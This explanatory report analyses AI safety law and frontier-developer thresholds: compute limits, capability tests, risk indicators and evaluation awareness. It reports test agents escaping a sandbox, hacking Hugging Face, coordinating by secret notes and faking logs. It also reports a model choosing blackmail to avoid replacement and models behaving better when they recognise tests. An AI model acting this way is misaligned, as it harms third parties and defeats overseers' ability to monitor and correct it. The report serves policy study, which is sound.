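In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure how good the models were at it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages.

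The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get into OpenAI's research network, where they moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its production database using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, counting more than 17,000 automated actions. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

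An outside investigation by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had coordinated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left secret notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and had agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

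OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The company published its account of the hack voluntarily. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but at a hearing on 10 August a senior official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

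### Which part of the law excluded it

Accounts of the reason differ. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause a catastrophe, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the law did not apply because of the model's stage of development. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, examines the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of incident, and finds the answer less certain.

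| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below this |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
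| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | The deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The first three kinds clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but under this law a loss of control counts only if it injures someone.

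The fourth kind is harder. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have been deceptive, but little was known about whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs that investigators reported in August strengthen the case for deception. The exclusion for tests is also narrower than KQED's account implies. It applies to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena read the clause the same way.

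The remaining requirement is a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury. One could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents had just done both on a small scale. But the state took the narrower view, and in December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still said it was unclear whether any incident in the past year had been reportable.

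The stage of development does not seem to have been the obstacle. The duty to publish information about a model begins when a developer makes it available to others, but the duty to report incidents has no such condition. The reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI's request would still close a possible gap, since a model halfway through training may not have reached 10²⁶ operations.

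The compute threshold could have been an obstacle, though the state did not give it as the reason. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it. If both of OpenAI's models had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had no duty to report the break-in even if people had died. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she could also have been referring to the compute threshold.

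The best reading is that the harm requirements ruled out three kinds of incident and the state did not think the fourth showed enough extra risk. This fits poorly with the rule's purpose. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before governments decide on stricter rules. An incident that has killed people will usually be public already. Arnold and Llerena add that a company may not know whether an event involved deception or greater risk until someone investigates it, and the report was supposed to prompt that investigation.

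The European rules worked better in this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU still doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. It recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation or internal use.

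OpenAI's proposal is narrower, covering conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it would miss an agent that sabotaged its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems.

### Capable models below the threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 was written for models such as Anthropic's, but its duties apply only to frontier models, which are those above that threshold. The state therefore could not have required transparency reports or incident reports for most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic published any information about them by choice or because of some other rule.

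The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute. They can estimate it from chip purchases, electricity use or a model's size, but companies have stopped publishing most of these figures. In this case, the public learned whether the models were above the threshold because a founder disclosed it.

A developer could in principle game the threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and lose almost nothing in capability. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and Anthropic already did much of that, so it had little reason to hold back a training run. A more likely explanation is that developers no longer need as much compute to make a capable model.

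### Why compute predicts capability less well

One cause is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through cleaner data, improved model designs and more efficient training. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at first would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The compute needed would fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁶ within a year, and below one of 10²⁵ within three.

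Another cause is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, writes 8 trillion tokens of training text. Writing each token takes only 2 operations per parameter, so the text requires 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²), or 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on this text and 2 trillion other tokens then takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

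| What counts towards the small model's total | Total |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Its own training and the writing of the text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Both of these and the large model's training | 1.61 × 10²⁶ |

The same small model can be below both thresholds, above only the European one, or above both, depending on which compute the law counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which puts this model just over 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 mentions compute used for the original training run and for later changes to the model, but not for generating training data.

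The third cause is the compute used when a model runs. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer, try many answers or work alongside copies of itself, none of which changes its training compute. Training compute was the same whether one agent or 700 attacked Hugging Face, although 700 agents can search for weaknesses much faster.

To keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. But chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford any given amount of compute, and lawmakers who want to cover only the leading few would have to raise it. American officials faced only the second problem when they repeatedly raised their export threshold for supercomputers. SB 53's yearly review is aimed at models "at the frontier", which is a relative standard like the systemic-bank score,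 but a model that falls behind the frontier can still be as dangerous as it was when it led.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds claim only that compute is a good enough way to choose which models deserve a closer look, after which tests and judgement can determine what the developer has to do. California's legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that it wanted to follow the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies with less advanced ones. A company with ten employees that adapts someone else's model to answer plumbing questions should not have to write a plan for preventing biological attacks.

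SB 53 protects companies that fine-tune another developer's frontier model fairly well, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. It does not inherit the original developer's total. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that this earlier bill would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a compute threshold that a state agency could set.

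Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. In that law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

As with other thresholds, regulators can more easily exempt a harmless model above the threshold than identify a dangerous one below it, because nobody has to test the models below it. The EU can still apply its rules to such a model by designating it individually. California cannot, although voluntary reports and protected whistleblowers may reveal some cases.

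How precise a threshold must be also depends on the duties it triggers. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover more where a reporting duty is light. By the same reasoning, a threshold that triggers only a short report can be low, because including a harmless model imposes little burden. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would still cost about $14 million under the earlier assumptions, so lowering California's threshold to that level would cover more companies but very few tiny ones.

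### Proposals to lower the threshold

The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents other companies disclosed after it changed the politics in Sacramento. On 18 November 2026, California published a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set minimum safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training and use. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

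Under proposals like these, a model's training compute would determine whether the state's main safety rules apply to it, not just whether its developer has to publish a document. If most of a leading company's models fall below the threshold, those rules would not cover them.

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill based on the report. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it as a tougher SB 53, with evaluators working inside companies, stronger enforcement and a compute threshold of 10²⁵, which would match the EU's. The bill would also apply to smaller companies, a change that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports.

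Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that AB 1 would also lower the harm threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, but the bill would also require companies to disclose such incidents.

If methods keep improving, capable models will eventually fall below the new threshold of 10²⁵ operations too, and the legislature will have to change it again unless it lets an agency do so. Wiener's original proposal for SB 53 gave the Attorney General some of that power, and its loss looks more serious now than it did in 2025. Congress may also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state rules on AI development for three years, though nobody has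 formally introduced it.

### A cap on research computing

A second bill from 7 December, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would use compute in a new way. From 1 April 2027, it would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The limit is meant to slow AI development, particularly the use of AI to improve AI. The bill does not yet specify the maximum share.

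The cap would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on this research in the previous twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. After last changing a new model's weights, these companies would also have to wait before using it to speed up their own AI development. During the wait, they could still train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The length of the wait is also undecided.

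Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms more telling. Their main concern is that companies could avoid the bill's wait of several months, and perhaps its cap, by doing their research with models below the training compute threshold of 10²⁵. They think methods are already improving so fast that a new model below the threshold could beat the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use after the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

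They also think companies could game the way computing is measured. The bill counts operations but lets each company choose how to measure them, which gives the most leeway to companies with several kinds of chip. Suppose a company uses 1,000 old chips for research and 1,000 new ones to serve customers. Each old chip does 1 unit of work a second. Each new chip does 1 unit a second when it calculates precisely and 4 when it calculates roughly.

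| Method of measurement | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise calculations on every chip | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 per cent |
| Each chip at its fastest | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 per cent |

Under a 30 per cent cap, the company breaks the rule by the first method and is well within it by the second, even though the same chips are doing the same research. A standard method would remove most of this choice, but the company could still decide which chips to assign to research.

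A cap on research's share of computing also does not, by itself, limit the amount of computing used for research. A company that uses 60 units for research and 40 for customers could meet a cap of 50 per cent by moving 10 units from research to customers, or by buying another 20 units for customers and leaving research at 60. Banks can similarly raise a capital ratio by finding more capital or by holding fewer assets. Buying more chips is expensive, and the company needs customers to pay for them. But if its total computing doubles in a year, a fixed percentage cap lets its research computing double too.

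These weaknesses matter more under SB 27 than under SB 53. A company that crosses SB 53's threshold has more paperwork, while one that exceeds SB 27's cap has to give up research it believes it needs to keep up with competitors. SB 27 would impose fines for each day of violation, but the state would rely on companies' own computing figures until independent checks begin in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect.

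## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

A developer can test what a trained model can do instead of guessing from the computation used to train it. Most leading developers have therefore written policies around *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included such thresholds in December 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

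### From a threat to a score

A developer starts with a threat scenario, such as a small group making and releasing a dangerous virus. It then identifies an ability that the group lacks and a model could supply, and sets the threshold at the point where a model supplies that ability. Finally, it designs an evaluation and decides what result would show that a model has reached the threshold. A mistake at any step affects the final decision, so even a precise score is of little use if the evaluation tests the wrong task.

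OpenAI's policy sets a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and a "Critical" threshold for models that let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Developers need a baseline to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

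A model's measured effect can depend on the baseline. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory task 2 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, 7 per cent with the best existing model and 8 per cent with a new one. The new model adds six percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only one compared with the best existing model. If each release is compared only with the last and adds one point, no single release will show a large increase, but ten releases will raise the novices' success rate by ten points.

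### One biology threshold in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had called the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than the same decision for earlier models.

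Anthropic's April system card for an earlier model lists several kinds of biology test. Experts probed the model for dangerous help, automated tests covered tasks related to each threshold, and *uplift trials* measured how much better people did at a task when they had the model.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by giving research problems to teams that could use the model. One problem was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another was about rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports by teams using an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

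| Step | Anthropic's version for CB-2 | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone develops a new biological or chemical weapon | Judged |
| Dangerous capability | Doing the work of rare experts | Judged |
| Threshold | The model "functionally" replaces those experts | Judged, with no number |
| Evaluation | Teams use the model on stand-in research problems | Judged, in choosing the problems |
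| Score | At most 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and 15 working days saved | Measured, through graders' opinions |
| Decision | Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 | Judged |

The numbers appear only near the end, and no published rule connects them to the decision. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. He also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. A feasibility score of 3 is reassuring, but without a threshold set in advance, Anthropic could also treat a 5 or 6 as reassuring.

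### How tests lose their force

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If one model answers 96 per cent of 200 virology questions correctly and the next answers 97 per cent, the difference is two questions, which could easily be luck. An easy test can still rule out danger when models fail it, but a pass shows little. Anthropic had this problem with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

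Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is known as *contamination*. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but has seen a quarter of them with their answers. It gets all of that quarter right and 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 25 + 45, or 70 per cent. On a test for dangerous abilities, this errs on the side of caution because it overstates the danger. But a developer can also plausibly blame contamination for a high score that is genuine, and dismiss it.

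Weak *elicitation* has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, it scores 5 per cent on a test that allows one attempt. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts and recognise a correct answer succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to full elicitation. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model itself, so someone with better software might have achieved more.

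It is also unclear how well the exercise measures what CB-2 is about, which is whether the model can replace an expert. Of the 32 participants across the two problems, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is evidence that the model saves experts time, but weaker evidence about whether it can replace them. Participants may also have misjudged how they would have managed alone, so a comparison group working without the model would be a better guide. Anthropic's description of the model's weaknesses bears more directly on CB-2. The company found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was.

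These problems get worse as models improve, because harder tests take longer to build and need more skilled graders. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's own evaluations that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### The same ability with different risks

Even a perfect measure of a model's abilities would miss much of the risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations doing biomedical or security research must apply for Mythos. A capability threshold treats the two alike, but the chance of an attack depends on who can use the model and which safeguards apply. The figures below are invented.

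| Release | People attempting an attack each year | Share who get past the safeguards | Chance that the model's help leads to success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, no safeguards | 200 | 100 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 |
| Open to all, strong safeguards | 200 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.02 |
| Vetted users, no safeguards | 1 | 100 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 |

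With the same model, the number of attacks varies 200-fold and can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent. Anthropic wanted the model to stop refusing harmless questions, and the model still refused work in virology and toxicology. Its capability stayed the same. The risk hardly changed if nearly all the newly allowed requests were innocent, but it tripled if the share of attackers who got through rose from 1 to 3 per cent.

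A capability threshold is still worth keeping because a company can loosen its filters in a day, and anyone who steals the model weights can run the model without them. Capability indicates how large the risk could become if every safeguard failed, much as START I counted eight warheads on a Trident missile even when it carried only four.

### Key risk indicators

Risk managers in other industries deal with this by measuring the danger and the protection separately. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a certain value too. Both values should follow from the company's *risk tolerance*, the largest risk it is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm.

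Suppose a company will tolerate one successful attack in fifty years, or 0.02 a year, and expects 200 attempts a year as before. Then the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, multiplied by 200 and by the chance that the model's help leads to success, must not exceed 0.02.

| Key risk indicator: chance that the model's help leads to success | Key control indicator: share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
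|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

If tests put the model's chance at 2 per cent and the safeguards stop only 99 per cent of attackers, the company has missed its own standard. Under this approach, it should pause development or deployment until the safeguards improve.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged twelve companies' policies by this standard. The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

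Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found among the twelve.

| Part of the policy | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
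| Overall | 18 per cent | 54 per cent |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy long-established practices from elsewhere. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role close to that of a chief risk officer. The combined score is lowest for analysis, which includes risk tolerance and the indicators derived from it. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

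These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not reflect what a company does. They also acknowledge that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, was also the lead author of the framework used as the standard, so a company with a different but sound approach might score badly. If much depended on the ratings, a company could easily game them by adding paragraphs to its policy. The ratings are more convincing as a list of what the policies omit. None of the twelve gives a usable answer to how much risk the company accepts.

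### Putting a number on acceptable harm

One remedy is to state the threshold itself as a probability and severity of harm. This would bring AI policies closer to established practice, though existing standards also define "risk" in more than one way. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so losing customers could count as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast the two definitions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and prefer the second for advanced AI.

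Existing rules and proposals go different distances towards such a threshold.

| Rule or proposal | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard used by Stelling and colleagues | The company states a maximum | The company states a maximum |
| Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Severe scale" | Combined with severity as additional expected harm, with no figure |
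| EU code of practice | Risk estimates may supplement capability tiers | Risk estimates may supplement capability tiers |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure, and the developer defines its own capability thresholds |

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both amount to 10 expected deaths, so a limit on expected harm treats them as equal. A company that states probability and severity separately can be stricter about the larger disaster, which is a reason to separate them for risks a society might not recover from.

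The probability is difficult to estimate. In the earlier example, the safeguarded model led to an estimated 0.02 attacks a year. If each of the three figures behind that estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be 27 times higher or lower, anywhere from one attack in about two years to one in 1,350 years. A company could defend almost any tolerance within that range, and the result would depend more on its choice of assumptions than on its tests.

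Aviation and nuclear power have decades of operating records that help narrow estimates of risk, while AI companies have few. A stated risk tolerance still helps explain why a company set a capability threshold or a filter standard where it did, and it lets outsiders check the reasoning and notice if the tolerance later rises. But if exceeding the tolerance triggered a burdensome duty, companies could currently argue too easily that they had not exceeded it.

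### The pressure to stay below the line

When crossing a capability threshold triggers demanding requirements, there is similar pressure to find that a model has not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky felt this pressure while working on Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, at which point the policy would have required security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

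A company has more reason to deny that its model has crossed a capability threshold when admitting it would lead to a larger loss. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has and the company carries on anyway, the company expects to lose 50 units, mostly through damage to its reputation. Its expected loss from denying the crossing is therefore 0.6 × 50, or 30 units. If admitting the crossing means a pause that would lose the company 100 units, it does better to deny it, even if it is certain the model has crossed. If admitting it means only a report and extra work, with a loss of 5 units, the company does better to admit it whenever it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 10 per cent.

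An escape clause does not solve this. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy's exception for reckless competitors would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Karnofsky concludes that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, like the goal of better filters against dangerous requests. He expects the people carrying out a requirement to follow its letter instead of its spirit if it seems unreasonable to them.

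Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework softened the consequence of reaching the threshold for automated AI research. Williams and Freund explain that a model reaching it committed Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals in its own roadmap. Anthropic presumably then had less reason to stay below the threshold.

### Just under a factor of two

Models came close to that threshold within months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version of the test that took effect in July 2026. A model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects its own overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work is a plausible cause.

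Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

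In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's review, it again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology decision, rejected this one.

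Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below 2. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in measuring progress, and the estimate also depends on the baseline. Suppose an index of capability rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much, by 12 points in the year before last and by 22 in the past year. Progress is then 2.2 times as fast as it was before AI contributed much, but 1.8 times as fast as in the year before last. The policy compares progress with the rate before AI contributed much, while the METR finding that Cotra cites, that progress had roughly doubled, compares it with the more recent rate.

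It also matters whether a reported speed-up refers to researchers' work or to overall progress. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Suppose larger training runs and better methods each add one unit of progress a year. If training runs grow no faster than before, doubling the total from two units to four requires better methods to add three, so work on methods must go three times as fast. If that work depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, and only labour increases, labour must grow by 3², or nine times. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A staff survey can therefore accurately report a twelvefold speed-up when overall progress has only doubled.

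### What writing it down achieves

Defenders of written thresholds can argue that the thresholds made this dispute possible. Anthropic's policy contained a definition and a number, so the company had to state whether it had reached them, and METR could disagree with a particular answer. This accountability also affects discussions inside the company. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues wanted to change the filters for dangerous requests, someone would often object that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a published report.

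Outsiders can use the record only if they can see enough of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot repeat the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

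A company can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes made since the previous report under separate headings for the automated research and new weapons thresholds. This makes the changes easy to find, which Stelling and colleagues say is often not the case at other companies. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders struggle to tell a weakened commitment from a sensible update without a log of changes.

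California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. That depends largely on how the company worded its commitments. Most of the twelve policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and a company that promised only to consider a pause can comply by discussing one and deciding against it.

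## Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

Two AI models with the same abilities can use them differently. One may stop when a task would require breaking into a stranger's computer, while the other carries on. Developers therefore also test how a model tends to behave, to find out what its aims are. These tests are a poor guide to its aims if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Regulators had a similar problem a decade ago with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

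### A test that a car could recognise

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. American rules limited these cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, per mile. Regulators checked this mainly in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

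In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. A car emitting 25 times the limit emits as much in 11 miles, roughly the length of the American test, as a car at the limit does in 275 miles.

The test was the same every time for good reasons. If two cars follow the same speeds at the same temperature, any difference in their readings comes from the cars. Manufacturers can also find out before production whether a design will pass. But a fixed test is easy to recognise, and this one took only about half an hour. The European Union added on-road tests in 2017 and at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit during these tests, partly because portable instruments are less accurate.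 Regulators accepted less precise measurements so that software could not easily distinguish the test from ordinary driving.

Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could look for the people who had ordered it, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to.

### How often models notice a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. By their measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test from a random pair of one test and one real case 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

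That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. Developers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit in September 2025. This figure is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model could try to avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. In a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The conclusion may not have caused the choice, since both came from the same reasoning. Tests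 on Sonnet 4.5 provided more direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of its tests, it misbehaves in 5.5 per cent of them. A successor that misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 95 per cent of its tests misbehaves in only 1.45 per cent of them. The successor looks almost four times as safe, but both models misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

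### Training on the test

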